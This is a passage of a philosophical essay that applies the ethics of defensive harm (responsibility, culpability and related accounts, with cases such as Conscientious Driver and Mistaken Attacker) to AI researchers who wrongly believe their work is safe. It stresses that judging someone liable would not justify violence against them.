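# Are AI researchers who act in good faith liable to defensive harm? The responsibility, culpability, causal and moral status accounts compared

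## Liability to defensive harm and the researchers to be judged

The ethics of defensive harm asks when a person may harm someone else to stop a threat, and why. Its standard examples involve armed attackers, but it also covers people who endanger others without meaning to, and some AI researchers may be among them. Suppose a researcher sincerely but wrongly believes that the system she is building is safe, and her work will cause a catastrophe that kills a great many people unless somebody stops it. Stopping the work would harm her, perhaps through the loss of her project or her job. Normally she would have a right not to have such a loss imposed on her. Philosophers of self-defence disagree about when people lose that right, and they disagree most about people like her, who intend no harm and may have done nothing that deserves blame.

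### What liability means

Philosophers usually treat this as a question about liability. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, adapts the term from legal theory to morality. On his definition, a person is liable to be killed if she has acted in such a way that killing her would neither wrong her nor violate her rights. He discusses only killing, for simplicity, but says that liability extends to other kinds of harmful treatment. More generally, a person is liable to a defensive harm when she has no right against someone imposing it to avert a threat.

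The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of a jealous attacker whose victim can stop him only by killing him. Because the attacker lacks a right against this harm, he has no standing to complain about it, no claim to compensation afterwards and no permission to fight back.

The threat must be unjust. McMahan defines an unjust threat as a threat of harm to which the victim is not herself liable. This definition relies on the concept of liability, which it is supposed to help explain, but the circularity matters little in the AI case. Nearly all the people an AI catastrophe would kill have done nothing to lose their rights, so a threat to them is unjust on anyone's account.

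A person is also always liable to some particular harm. Quong (2013), in *Proportionality in Defensive Harm*, imagines Albert, who is about to break someone's finger because that person won't go out with him. Albert has lost his right against some harms, but killing him to save a finger goes far beyond them. So the question of whether the researcher is liable is incomplete unless it specifies the harm. She might be liable to losing her funding but not her liberty.

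Writers disagree about why a liable attacker lacks a right against being killed. Some say that he forfeits a right he used to have. Others, including Kaila Draper, hold that he never had a right against being killed in those circumstances. Victor Tadros's work suggests a broader notion, on which people are liable to any burden that they have no right against bearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this notion with taxes, which a woman can be liable to pay without having forfeited anything. Calling someone liable therefore need not accuse her of anything.

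### Desert, the lesser evil and favouring oneself

Liability is different from desert. McMahan points out that if a person deserves harm, there is a reason to harm her even when everyone could come away unhurt, whereas liability supplies no such reason. Helen Frowe, writing in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the example of a poisoner whose victim has already swallowed a fatal dose with no antidote. Harming the poisoner can no longer defend anybody, so in Frowe's view he is no longer liable to defensive harm, whatever he may deserve. The same would be true of a researcher who has already shut her dangerous project down for good, though people might still argue about whether she deserves punishment.

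Harming someone can also be permissible even though she keeps her right not to be harmed. In the trolley case, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side-track, where it kills one workman. The workman keeps his right not to be killed. If diverting the trolley is permissible, it is because five deaths are so much worse than one. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification. It requires the good achieved to far outweigh the harm done, and most people think that somebody owes compensation to the person harmed.

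A catastrophe is so much worse than the loss of a job that, once the facts are fixed, a lesser-evil justification for stopping the researcher by taking away her job is probably available on every account of liability, even those on which she has lost no right. Her liability mostly affects whether she can claim compensation afterwards. Homeowners whose houses the state demolishes to make way for a road may not fight off the demolition crew, but they can claim compensation. A researcher who is not liable is in roughly the same position, whereas a liable researcher has no such claim. Liability also affects who should bear a harm that could fall on more than one person, because several writers give less weight to harm to a liable person when they rank the options.

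The remaining justification is personal to the defender. Many philosophers think people need not make large sacrifices to help strangers because they have an agent-relative prerogative, a permission to give extra weight to their own lives and interests. Quong and some others extend this prerogative to harming, so that a person may sometimes kill to save herself even when the person she kills is not liable and the killing is not the lesser evil. Because everyone has the prerogative, the other party may fight back, whereas a liable person may not. Critics object that this seems to let a starving person eat a baby, and proponents have had to add principles that rule out using the prerogative against innocent bystanders. The prerogative also fits regulators poorly, because they act on behalf of strangers.

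### Facts, evidence and belief

Whether the researcher does anything wrong depends on the sense of "wrong". Derek Parfit distinguished several senses in chapter 7 of *On What Matters*, and *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if her beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if she believed what the available evidence gives her decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true. An act can be permissible in each of these senses too.

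In the article's example, a man snatches a piece of candy from a baby and throws it in the dirt for his own amusement, not knowing that it contains a deadly poison. He acts wrongly given what he believes, although he in fact saves the baby's life. The researcher's case is closer to the reverse, in which a kind man lets the baby eat the candy and the baby dies. His act is permissible given his beliefs but a terrible mistake given the facts. If he had seen a warning on the wrapper and failed to draw the obvious conclusion, he would still mean well, but his evidence would no longer support letting the baby eat the candy.

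The same article doubts that "wrong" has all these senses. Perhaps it has a single sense, which people apply given the facts, given the evidence or given what someone believes. But the article also finds a problem with the idea of what someone ought to do "given only" a limited set of facts, since every fact that counts for or against an act depends on further facts for its force. It finds neither view satisfactory. This dispute is about the meaning of a word, and however it is resolved, we can still ask separate questions about the facts, the researcher's evidence and the researcher's beliefs, and the answers can differ.

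The law also has to choose among these standards. Frowe notes that British law on self-defence uses a belief-relative one, based on what the defender sincerely believed, whether or not the belief was reasonable. She finds it troubling that mistaken beliefs could determine whether harming someone is permissible. Philosophers of liability have mostly asked instead what is permissible given all the facts. In his discussion of proportionality, for example, Quong assumes that nobody is mistaken about anything or uncertain about what will happen. This assumption helps to isolate one variable at a time, but it is awkward to apply to AI, where the facts that matter most lie in the future.

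### Responsible without being to blame

To be culpable for a threat is to be blameworthy for it. Moral responsibility, as these writers use the term, requires much less. Michael Otsuka, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, holds that someone is morally responsible for a threat if she is of sound mind, in control of what she does and aware that it is dangerous. Quong calls McMahan's notion of responsibility "pretty thin", since a person can be responsible in this sense without deserving praise or blame.

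Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, distinguishes responsibility from culpability with the example of a foreign dignitary at a reception. A guest reaches out to shake her hand. Unknown to him, a third party has projected a realistic hologram of a pistol onto his hand. The dignitary, who is used to threats on her life, reasonably concludes that the guest has come to assassinate her and calmly draws her own gun. She knows what she is doing and what is likely to follow, so she is responsible for the threat to the guest, but nobody could fairly blame her for it.

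Otsuka's first two conditions are easy to apply to AI researchers, who are generally sane and in control of their work. The third, awareness of the danger, is harder to apply. A researcher who believes that her system is safe seems unaware that what she is doing is dangerous, but she may know that work of this kind carries some risk, as people know that driving does. Theorists of responsibility have to settle whether that is enough awareness.

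### Three test cases

Philosophers test every account of liability on much the same few stories, and three of them come up constantly.

In McMahan's Conscientious Driver case, a woman keeps her car in good repair and always drives with care. One day a freak accident sends the car out of control towards a pedestrian. The car will kill the pedestrian unless the pedestrian destroys it with an explosive, which would also kill the driver. The driver intended no harm and was not negligent, but she chose to drive knowing that driving carries a tiny risk of killing someone in such an accident.

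In Mistaken Attacker, the identical twin of a notorious murderer is driving through a remote area on a stormy night when his car breaks down. Unaware that his brother has escaped from prison and may be hiding nearby, he knocks at the nearest house to ask to use the telephone. The frightened householder, Resident, takes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. The twin can save himself only by killing Resident. Resident intends to stab the man at his door, but he is mistaken about who the man is, and a reasonable person could make the same mistake.

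The Falling Person case goes back to Robert Nozick. The wind blows someone down a well, and the falling body will crush a man at the bottom unless he vaporises it with his ray gun. If he doesn't fire, he dies and the person who fell survives. (Otsuka reports that the well was Nozick's and that other philosophers added the wind.) Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a similar case in which a villain pushes a man off a cliff above a sunbather. The falling person does nothing in either case, yet many people feel that the person below may defend himself. McMahan (2018) thinks this feeling is hard to justify, because the falling person, like a bystander, has forfeited nothing, and killing one person to save another is not ordinarily a lesser evil.

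On the responsibility account, the driver and Resident are liable; on the culpability account, none of the three is; on Thomson's causal account, all three are; and on Quong's moral status account, only Resident is. AI research fits none of these cases neatly, because in each of them one person is about to kill another directly and within seconds, whereas researchers work in large groups over years, and any harm they do may pass through many other people's actions before it reaches a victim. The cases are useful because they separate factors that are mixed together in real life, above all taking a known risk, being mistaken about the facts and simply being in the wrong place.

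### What liability leaves open

The test cases are nearly all about killing, but harm in this debate also includes injury, a halted project, a lost job, a fine or confiscated equipment. McMahan stresses that the costs in Conscientious Driver cannot be divided, because either the driver or the pedestrian must die. If the pedestrian could save herself by accepting a minor injury and inflicting one on the driver, he thinks she might be obliged to do that, because the driver is not to blame. By contrast, the costs of stopping research can usually be divided, since a government can close a project and pay the people who worked on it, or restrict one line of work and leave the rest alone.

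Liability is neither necessary nor sufficient for harming someone to be permissible, as Quong says. A justified attack in a just war may kill bystanders who are not liable, and harming someone who is liable can be wrong if the consequences for others would be bad enough.

Narrow proportionality limits how much harm a liable person is liable to, and writers dispute whether good faith lowers that limit. Quong compares two versions of Albert. In one, Albert is walking, lost in thought, and negligently misses a warning sign, so his next step will send rocks down onto Betty's leg. In the other, he pushes the rocks at her out of spite. It seems plausible that a defender may do more harm to the second Albert than to the first, and most philosophers explain this by his greater responsibility. Quong accepts that the cases differ but rejects the explanation. On his view, the limit depends on how stringent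 a right the attacker threatens to violate. For an honest researcher, the question is whether sincerity lowers the limit when the right at stake is the right not to be killed, which is about as stringent as rights get.

Defensive harm must also be necessary, meaning that a defender must use the least harmful adequate means. Frowe describes a murderer who chases his victim to the edge of a cliff, unaware that the victim has a gun and a parachute. Shooting the murderer would be wrong, since the victim can parachute to safety, but philosophers disagree about whether it would also wrong the murderer. Internalists, who treat necessity as a condition of liability, say that it would, because nobody can be liable to unnecessary harm. Frowe, an externalist, says that the murderer has lost his right not to be shot, and that shooting him is wrong because of a more general duty not to inflict gratuitous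 harm.

Her position is more plausible for murderers than for people who are honestly mistaken. If the twin could escape Resident by stepping aside but killed him instead, it is hard to deny that Resident would have a complaint of his own. Researchers who act in good faith would have an even stronger complaint, because they would presumably stop if someone convinced them that they were wrong. Showing them the evidence is therefore one of the available means, and it does them almost no harm. It may not work, and whether a harsher measure is necessary depends partly on the odds. A defender need not choose a gentle measure with a one in ten chance of success over a harsh one with a nine in ten chance, but if the gentle one's chance is seven in ten, it begins to look obligatory.

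Frowe argues that a defender's belief that someone is a threat, however sincere and reasonable, cannot take away that person's rights. If a campaigner reasonably mistakes a harmless project for a deadly one and wrecks it, the campaigner has wronged the people who ran it. Nobody knows the facts about AI that philosophers can stipulate in their examples, which is a large part of why judging a researcher liable would not justify violence against them.

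### Four researchers

People who act in good faith can be in quite different states of mind, and the accounts of liability treat those states differently. Four imagined researchers cover most of the range. They do not come from the self-defence literature, and none portrays a real person.

- The well-founded researcher believes that her work is safe, and her evidence supports the belief.
- The unfounded researcher believes just as sincerely that her work is safe, but her evidence does not support it.
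- The risk-accepting researcher thinks the work safe enough. She sees a small chance of catastrophe and judges that the benefits outweigh it.
- The lesser-evil researcher thinks the work dangerous and does it anyway, because she believes that leaving it to others would be worse.

For all four, suppose that the work would in fact lead to catastrophe unless someone stopped it. Nobody is in a position to know this about a real project. Philosophers stipulate the freak accident in Conscientious Driver so that they can ask what follows, and this supposition serves the same purpose. It holds until the accounts' verdicts can be compared.

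Given the supposition, none of the four acts permissibly in the fact-relative sense. This includes the lesser-evil researcher, so long as stopping her really would avert the catastrophe, because then leaving the work to others would not have been worse. The well-founded researcher does act permissibly given her evidence and given her beliefs, like the kindly man with the unmarked candy. The unfounded researcher acts permissibly only given her beliefs, like the man who saw the wrapper.

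The risk-accepting researcher is harder to place, since she need not have misjudged the odds. She thought the chance of harm was small, and perhaps it was on her evidence, but the harm occurred. Whether she acted permissibly, even given her own beliefs, depends on the moral question of whether benefits to many people can justify risking the lives of others who never agreed to it. The lesser-evil researcher has made a factual mistake about what other people would do, but she knows that her work is dangerous. She therefore meets Otsuka's third condition without any argument over how much awareness is enough.

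## The responsibility account: liability for a knowing risk

According to the responsibility account, moral responsibility for an unjust threat is enough to make someone liable to defensive harm, and she need not be to blame. Michael Otsuka defended this account in 1994, and McMahan developed it in 2005 and in his book *Killing in War* (2009). On this view, a researcher who is blameless because she acted in good faith can still be liable. If she was of sound mind, in control of her work and aware that it was dangerous, and the work actually threatens innocent people, she has no right against the proportionate harm needed to stop it.

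The argument for the account appeals to fairness. If a serious harm must fall on one of two blameless people, and only one of them chose to do something she knew could endanger others, it seems fairer for the harm to fall on her. Kaila Draper gave a brief version of this argument in 1993, as Otsuka notes. Someone who lives in a dangerous area justifiably buys a handgun, and later shoots at a neighbour whom he reasonably mistakes for an attacker. He knew that guns are dangerous and accepted the danger for his own security, so if one of the two has to die, it seems fair that he should.

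Otsuka describes such a person as gambling with her own immunity from harm. He compares her bad luck to what the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called bad option luck, the result of a gamble that a person could have anticipated and declined, such as buying a share that then falls. Bad luck that involves no such gamble, such as being hit by an unpredictable meteorite, is brute luck. It may be unfair to leave the meteorite's victim to bear his loss, but the investor cannot make that complaint.

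A choice that leads to a bad outcome is not always a gamble. Otsuka points out that the meteorite's victim also made a choice, because he could have sat at a different table. Yet we would not treat him like a gambler who lost everything at roulette. This is a reason to reject the objection that every choice is a gamble because any act could, improbably, lead to someone's death.

### When the cost cannot be shared

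McMahan admits that Driver's responsibility is slight. The pedestrian could also have avoided the accident, by staying at home, but Driver chose to drive a car for her own purposes, knowing that it might kill someone. McMahan thinks this small difference is enough to make Driver liable because one of them must bear all the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later argued more generally that if several people are responsible for an unjust threat and the harm involved in averting it cannot be divided, the most responsible person should bear all of it.

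For an AI project, this would put the executive who knew most about the danger ahead of a junior engineer who knew little in the order of liability. But the engineer might still have to bear part of the burden of stopping research, which can usually be divided.

Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, accepts that Driver is liable but finds it draconian to make her liable to be killed for a trace of responsibility. On Bazargan's Complex Account, the less responsible someone is for a harm, the less harm she is liable to, so a person who bears ten per cent of the responsibility is liable to at most ten per cent of that harm. Driver is then liable to substantial harm but not to death. The pedestrian may still kill her if there is no other way to survive, because killing someone who is liable to a good deal of harm is a lesser evil than letting her kill someone who is liable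 to none. The percentages are hard to take literally, but the account fits the case of researchers, since even a modest share of responsibility for a death would plausibly make them liable to lose their jobs.

### Driver, Resident and Caller

Both Driver and Resident are liable on this account. Each acts reasonably on the evidence, but neither is justified given all the facts, because nothing justifies driving a car that is about to run somebody over or stabbing a harmless visitor. McMahan thinks Resident may come closer than Driver to escaping liability, since he may have had no way of discovering the truth in time. But Resident at least knows he is threatening someone, so he is responsible for making sure the threat is not unjust. Bazargan ranks them the other way round, because choosing to kill a particular person is a much greater moral risk than choosing to drive. Honest researchers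 are more like Driver, because they do not mean to harm anyone.

McMahan once believed that anyone who causes harm through voluntary action is at least slightly responsible for it. Another case, Cell Phone, changed his mind. A villain has secretly rigged a man's phone so that his next call will detonate a bomb and kill an innocent person. The man, usually known as Caller, is sane and calls freely, but he cannot know that the call could hurt anyone. McMahan concludes that Caller is no more liable than the Falling Person, because making phone calls, unlike driving, is not an activity that people know to be risky.

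But Driver and Caller seem to differ only in degree. Someone could have rigged a phone, just as a well-maintained car could go out of control, and both are very unlikely. McMahan admits there is a problem about how probable a harm must be to count as foreseeable, and sets it aside.

Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, illustrates the difficulty by replacing Caller with a homeowner whose light switch will, through an extraordinary series of coincidences, cause a lightning flash that kills his neighbour. Neither Driver nor the homeowner could foresee the harm if "foreseeable" means that it would come as no surprise, but both could if it means that the harm was conceivable.

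Setting a numerical threshold doesn't help much. Suppose an activity counts as risky if an hour of it has more than a one in a million chance of seriously harming an innocent person. An experienced owner walking a gentle dog could hardly tell whether her walk counted as risky. There may not be a correct answer, since the probability depends on whether we compare her with all dog walkers, with experienced ones, or with experienced ones in a particular year.

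Burri proposes that an activity is foreseeably risky when, given the evidence, people may do it only if they take certain precautions. Driving is foreseeably risky because drivers must get proper training, slow down in bad weather and stay sober, whereas switching on a light requires no precautions. She adds two restrictions. First, dangers that nobody has reason to suspect don't count. If inhaling other people's bad breath turned out to cause lung cancer, those who had chatted with bad breath before the discovery would not be responsible. Second, the harm must come from one of the dangers that the precautions are meant to prevent. If the noise of a carefully driven car startles a heart patient on his porch and he dies, the driver is not responsible.

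This gives a principled line between Driver and Caller, but it still depends on how much danger makes a precaution obligatory, which is a matter of degree. People have long agreed on the basic precautions for driving. Where the precautions are in dispute, as they may be in a new field of research, the line will be less clear.

### A researcher who has heard the warnings

A researcher who has never come across the idea that her work could cause a catastrophe, and has no reason to suspect it, is like Caller. The case of a researcher who has heard warnings and doesn't believe them is less clear. Otsuka jokes that Caller is not responsible unless reading McMahan has alerted him to the lethal effects of his phone, but a philosopher's invented story is no evidence that anyone has rigged a real phone. A person who ignores a baseless warning is still in Caller's position. If the police announced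 that they had found several rigged phones in the city, Caller would have to get his phone checked before using it. If he used it unchecked, he would be risking other people's lives.

On Burri's test, then, a warning can make a researcher liable only if it is credible enough to oblige her to take precautions. But she doesn't have to believe it. Driver believes nothing will go wrong when she sets off, and she is still liable. A researcher who takes the warnings seriously, runs the tests they call for and reasonably concludes that her system is safe is also like Driver, so long as the tests can only reduce the danger. If they could rule it out as reliably as opening up a phone can rule out a detonator, she would be like Caller again. Whether real researchers are more like Driver or Caller therefore depends partly on what they have been told.

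Researchers might also say that any harm would come through other people's decisions. McMahan describes an official whose bad legal arguments allow interrogators to torture innocent suspects. He thinks the official is liable, despite never touching a prisoner, because he helped to cause the torture. By contrast, a murderer's mother is not liable for having him, even though she could have foreseen a tiny chance that he would grow up to kill. McMahan doesn't say exactly which causal connections transmit responsibility. Someone who builds a dangerous system for others to use seems closer to the official, and someone who once taught the builder mathematics seems closer to the mother.

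### How a careful person can lose a right

Many people find it unfair that Driver could lose any right. She did everything she was morally required to do, and we already took the small chance of an accident into account when we judged that she was allowed to drive.

Bazargan answers with an example from the law of private necessity, which allows people to damage someone else's property to save themselves from a much greater harm. A walker who is bleeding badly breaks a window to get into an empty cabin, where he bandages his wounds and calls for help. He is right to do so, but he still owes the owner for the window and the medical supplies. Perhaps it is unfair to make him pay, but it would be more unfair to make the owner pay. So a person can lose the right not to have a cost imposed on her without doing anything wrong.

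An opponent could reply that paying compensation afterwards is different from suffering harm beforehand, since the cabin's owner would not be allowed to keep the walker out. Bazargan answers that the walker's act is permissible given all the facts, so keeping him out would stop him from doing something he has decisive reason to do. Driver has no such reason to keep going towards the pedestrian.

Bazargan does not claim to have proved that Driver is liable, and being blown up is a much greater harm than having to pay for a window. Losing a research grant is closer to paying for a window, so the argument supports researchers' liability better than Driver's, which it was meant to support.

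English and American tort law gives the account less support, because it would not make a careful driver pay even for injuring a pedestrian. Bazargan attributes this to the social usefulness of driving, which benefits pedestrians too, and thinks the law might well treat someone differently if their legal backyard firework hit a passer-by in the eye. AI researchers could claim the same exemption as drivers only if their work benefits the public on the whole, and whether it does is part of what people disagree about.

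### Is the gamble fair?

Seth Lazar raised two objections in 2009, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. He argued that doing something slightly risky and then having bizarre bad luck is too trivial to remove a right as weighty as the right not to be killed. He also argued that the pedestrian took a risk too, since she could foresee that a car might go out of control while she was walking beside a road. If both are partly responsible, tossing a coin might be fairer than making Driver bear all the harm.

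Bazargan answers the second objection by imagining the accident in a poor village where cars are rare. The driver runs some risk of hitting one of the many villagers, but each villager's chance of being hit is too small for going for a walk there to count as a gamble. Otsuka replies differently. Suppose the driver has fallen out and the car contains only a small child. The pedestrian then seems to have less justification for destroying the car, although her own life is worth just as much to her. Otsuka thinks this is because the driver was liable and the child isn't.

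Neither of Lazar's objections does much to show that AI researchers are not liable. Losing a project is a far smaller harm than being killed, so it should take less to make someone liable to it. And the people an AI catastrophe would kill could not have avoided the risk by staying at home.

Burri challenges the fairness argument itself. She imagines a society in which everyone has the same opportunities and preferences and drives about equally often. One driver loses control of her car. The pedestrian in her path can say that she chose to drive, but he drives just as often, so the only difference between them is luck. Similarly, if two investors do the same research and buy shares, but only one makes money, their choices don't show that they deserve different outcomes.

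Burri also argues that respect for people's choices cannot determine which costs those choices should carry. A society could make careful drivers bear the cost of their accidents, or leave that cost with whoever suffers it, and either rule could be fair if everyone knew about it in advance. She concludes that responsibility for a risk supports liability only if five conditions hold: people have equal opportunities, they could reasonably have avoided the gamble, everyone knows that risk-takers must bear the cost, some independent moral reason favours that rule, and people do not all impose similar risks on one another.

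AI research meets some of these conditions better than driving does. Many researchers could do other skilled work, and a small number of people impose the risk on everyone else. But opportunities are far from equal, and there is no common understanding that researchers will bear the harm from any catastrophe. Many researchers are better off than most of the people they might endanger, which may be a reason to make them bear the harm, but Burri would say this reason comes from equality, not responsibility.

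Her deeper worry is that liability shouldn't depend on background conditions like these, so she suspects that culpability is what really matters. Defenders of the responsibility account could still appeal to the simpler idea that the person who chose the risk should bear the resulting harm. The example of the equally keen drivers weakens that idea, but it is more plausible when one side took no comparable risk.

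### Good reasons and "justification defeats liability"

Some researchers hope that their work will cure diseases or save lives. McMahan considers a similar case, in which an ambulance driver loses control on the way to an accident and is about to hit a pedestrian. He thinks that she is liable too, because reaching the accident is not important enough to justify knowingly killing a pedestrian. If her reason for driving did protect her, we would also have to decide whether the same is true of someone taking his child to the doctor, his sick dog to the vet, or a paper to a philosophy colloquium, and McMahan sees no principled place to draw the line.

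McMahan makes an exception for people whose reasons justify what they do given all the facts. In his example, a pilot fighting a just war is about to bomb a military target. The explosion will kill civilians across the border in a neutral country, but the target is important enough to justify this. The pilot is responsible for threatening people who are not liable, but he isn't liable himself. McMahan sums this up as "justification defeats liability". He finds it hard to see how anyone could lose her protection against being killed just by acting in a morally justified way. The civilians may still shoot the pilot down, because people needn't always submit to being wronged, but the pilot may kill them first, and McMahan thinks that outsiders must stay neutral.

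Uwe Steinhoff, David Rodin and several others disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think that posing a threat of unjust harm is enough for liability, even if the threat is justified. One argument for this view is that we owe compensation to people whose rights we justifiably infringe. But a right to compensation doesn't always include a right to prevent the harm. Homeowners in the path of a new road, for example, may be entitled to compensation but not to block the road. Another problem with the critics' view is that it makes the bystander who saves the five in the trolley case liable to be killed by the workman.

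If a lesser-evil researcher were right that others would do something worse in her place, she would be like the pilot. On McMahan's view, she would not be liable, and outsiders would not be justified in stopping her. But the imagined researcher is wrong, so she is in the same position as the ambulance driver, even though she sincerely believes she is justified.

The gambling argument is weaker if, on her evidence, the person who took the risk had a duty to act. In a variation on Resident, the man at the door is the twin of a notorious child-killer, and a mother has every reason to believe that he has come to murder her child. Parents plausibly have a duty to protect their children, so on her evidence she must attack him. Lars Christie and Victor Tadros press this kind of objection. Gambles are normally optional, and it seems unfair for her to lose her rights by doing what seemed to be her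 duty. She still did more than her visitor to create the danger, but she can hardly be said to have gambled. Few researchers could raise this objection in their own defense, since most are free to quit.

### What the account says about the four researchers

The risk-accepting researcher is the clearest case of liability because she knowingly took the risk. The low probability of harm doesn't exempt her, because Driver's risk was also low. The lesser-evil researcher is liable for the same reason, unless she is right about what others would do or, perhaps, unless her evidence made it her duty to continue.

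The unfounded researcher's liability may depend on how the awareness condition is worded. Otsuka's version requires actual awareness of the danger, so a researcher might escape liability by never looking at the evidence. McMahan's version also covers people who ought to have foreseen a significant risk, so she is liable under it. She may be liable to more harm than Driver, because McMahan thinks that liability increases with culpability and she may well have been negligent.

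If the well-founded researcher's evidence shows that work like hers poses no danger worth guarding against, she is like Caller and is not liable, even though the work will cause a catastrophe. If she only has good evidence that she has made a dangerous kind of work safe, she is like Driver.

McMahan and Bazargan are both internalists about necessity, meaning they hold that no one is liable to unnecessary harm. On their view, if withdrawing a liable researcher's funding would stop the project, harming her in any worse way would violate her rights.

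## The culpability account: liability only for the blameworthy

On the culpability account, a person is liable to defensive harm only if she is to blame for what she is doing. Being responsible in Otsuka's thin sense is not enough. A researcher who did everything anyone could fairly ask of her would keep all her rights, even if the system she built was about to kill many people.

The account's best-known advocate is the criminal law scholar Kimberly Ferzan. In *Culpable Aggression*, Ferzan (2012) argues that only culpable people are liable. On her view, an aggressor loses her right to life if she has formed an intention to kill the defender purposefully, knowingly or recklessly, she has no justification or excuse, and killing her is the defender's only way to survive. The defender may then kill as many such aggressors as he needs to, third parties may help only the defender, and nobody owes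 the aggressors compensation.

### Why bad luck does not forfeit a right

Defenders of the responsibility account compare Driver to a gambler who has lost a bet. Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, reports that Ferzan and David Rodin find this implausible because Driver did everything morality could fairly ask of her. Ferzan, in an early draft of *Forfeiture and Self-Defense*, distinguishes accepting a risk from forfeiting a right, which helps explain why. Skiers accept the risk of a broken leg simply because skiing sometimes breaks legs. An attacker loses his right against defensive force because losing it is a fitting moral response to what he chose to do. If forfeiture depended on how predictable defensive force was, attackers would lose more rights where more people carry guns.

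Ferzan thinks the loss is fitting because the attacker treats his victim as if she had no right against harm while relying on his own right to protect him from her. Ferzan compares him to a defendant in an American criminal trial who murders a witness. Defendants normally have a right to confront the witnesses against them, but if this defendant kept that right, the murder would give him an unfair advantage over people who obey the rules.

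Driver has taken no such advantage. She chose to drive, but there was nothing wrong with that choice for her to recognise, and she took the care she owed other people. The same is true of a researcher who handled a known risk as well as anyone could.

This explains well why culpable attackers lose rights, but it doesn't show that only culpable people can lose them. The injured walker who breaks into a cabin has to pay for the window although he took no unfair advantage of the owner. Perhaps it takes more to lose a right to life than a right to some money. If so, the appeal to bad luck is a strong objection to killing Driver but a weaker one to closing down a careful researcher's project.

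Arneson (2018), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, supports the account in a different way, by comparing how many blameworthy and innocent attackers a victim may kill. Most people would let the victim of an attempted murder kill as many as an entire army of villains to save his life, though surely not a billion. Even people who would let him kill one innocent attacker would not let him kill many, and they might allow only one if the attackers were helplessly falling on him. Arneson thinks this is probably because an attacker's blameworthiness makes a large difference to what a defender may do.

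### Fault forfeits first

Under Arneson's own principle, "fault forfeits first", if somebody must suffer and one person is significantly more to blame for the situation than anyone else, the harm should go to her, other things being equal. Because of that condition, the principle doesn't license killing an unlimited number of guilty people to spare one who is less guilty. It also leaves open whether a defender may harm a blameless person when nobody is at fault, although Arneson separately suggests that culpability is necessary for liability.

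Arneson's ranking gives fault more weight than causation. In one of his examples, you are driving up a narrow mountain road when an armoured vehicle with an innocent driver comes down towards you. You can destroy it or swerve onto the shoulder, where a man who wants you dead is throwing snowballs at your car to distract you. The snowballs have no effect, but Arneson thinks you must swerve, killing the man and sparing the innocent driver.

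The blame has to concern the situation at hand. It would make no difference if the man on the shoulder were a bank robber who had never heard of you. Arneson also thinks that a guilty person's interests always count for something. Even Hitler, in his view, merits the minimal consideration of not suffering serious harm when others could avoid it without losing anything significant.

In an AI project, fault forfeits first could distinguish between people whose causal contributions look much the same. Suppose a manager hides alarming test results from the engineers, who keep building the system in good faith. If the burden of stopping the project can fall on either, it should fall on the manager, even though the engineers are the ones building the system.

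### Blame without a threat

A person can also be to blame without being dangerous. In the Roulette case, a woman loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a man's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. He kills her before she can fire. The bullet turns out to have been in a different chamber, so she would not have hurt him.

McMahan's *Self-Defense and Culpability* (2005) responds to an earlier paper in which Ferzan argued that the man is justified. She held at the time that he has a right to use defensive force only if the other person is in fact culpable. If so, his beliefs about whether force is necessary and proportionate settle whether he may use it. The harm from an honest mistake therefore falls on the person whose wrongdoing forced him to decide.

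Ferzan extends the idea to people who only pretend to be dangerous. In *The Bluff* (2017), she argues that an insincere act can change a person's rights if that person culpably makes someone else believe they have forfeited them. A developer who falsely claimed to have a lethal system to frighten a government into paying him would be such a bluffer, but researchers who act in good faith are not.

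McMahan's main question about this view is what the person has to be culpable for. In his Basement Window case, a woman is firing at a man who has secretly loaded her gun with blanks. A second, unconnected attacker is about to shoot him from a small window, and he can survive only by killing the woman so that her body blocks the window. She is as culpable as a murderer, but she is not responsible for the threat he faces. If he may kill her anyway, it is hard to see why he couldn't do the same to someone who attacked him a year ago, or to a passer-by who is lying to his wife on the phone. McMahan feels that killing the woman would be permissible, but he admits he doesn't know where to draw the line.

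His Vicious Pinch case is a more serious problem for Ferzan's earlier view. A bad-tempered woman is about to pinch a man. He mistakes this for a lethal attack, fails to notice that he could walk away, and kills her with a blow meant only to knock her out. Because she is culpable, on that view his beliefs would justify what he did, even if they were unreasonable.

The same point applies to anyone tempted to act against researchers on their own judgement. A campaigner could be right that a researcher was to blame for something and still be wrong about how dangerous her work was and what it would take to stop it. He might easily be wrong about the blame too. Arneson observes that in most real cases people can't work out who is most culpable and are tempted to twist the answer to suit themselves, so he thinks the law may be right to give culpability less weight than morality does.

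### Four degrees of fault

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962) gives the standard definitions of four degrees of fault in criminal law. People cause a death purposely if they aim at it, and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death, and negligent if they should be aware of such a risk but are not.

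Good faith rules out purpose and knowledge, at least knowledge concerning one's own victims, but it doesn't always rule out recklessness. A researcher who sincerely believes that her work carries no serious danger isn't consciously disregarding one, but she may be if she sees a serious danger and sincerely believes the risk is worth taking, because her sincerity doesn't make the risk justifiable. Arneson's example of recklessness is a rock climber who climbs without a rope above a busy hiking path, though he isn't skilled enough to make a fall very unlikely. He doesn't want to land on anyone and probably expects not to.

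The worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be for the risk to be substantial. A one in a thousand chance of losing a day's data is trivial, but the same chance of killing millions of people is substantial, and only enormous benefits could justify it.

Ferzan's conditions for liability include recklessness but not negligence. The liability of researchers who believe their work is safe therefore depends largely on whether they are merely negligent, and on whether negligence can hide some other fault.

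### Ignorance and blame

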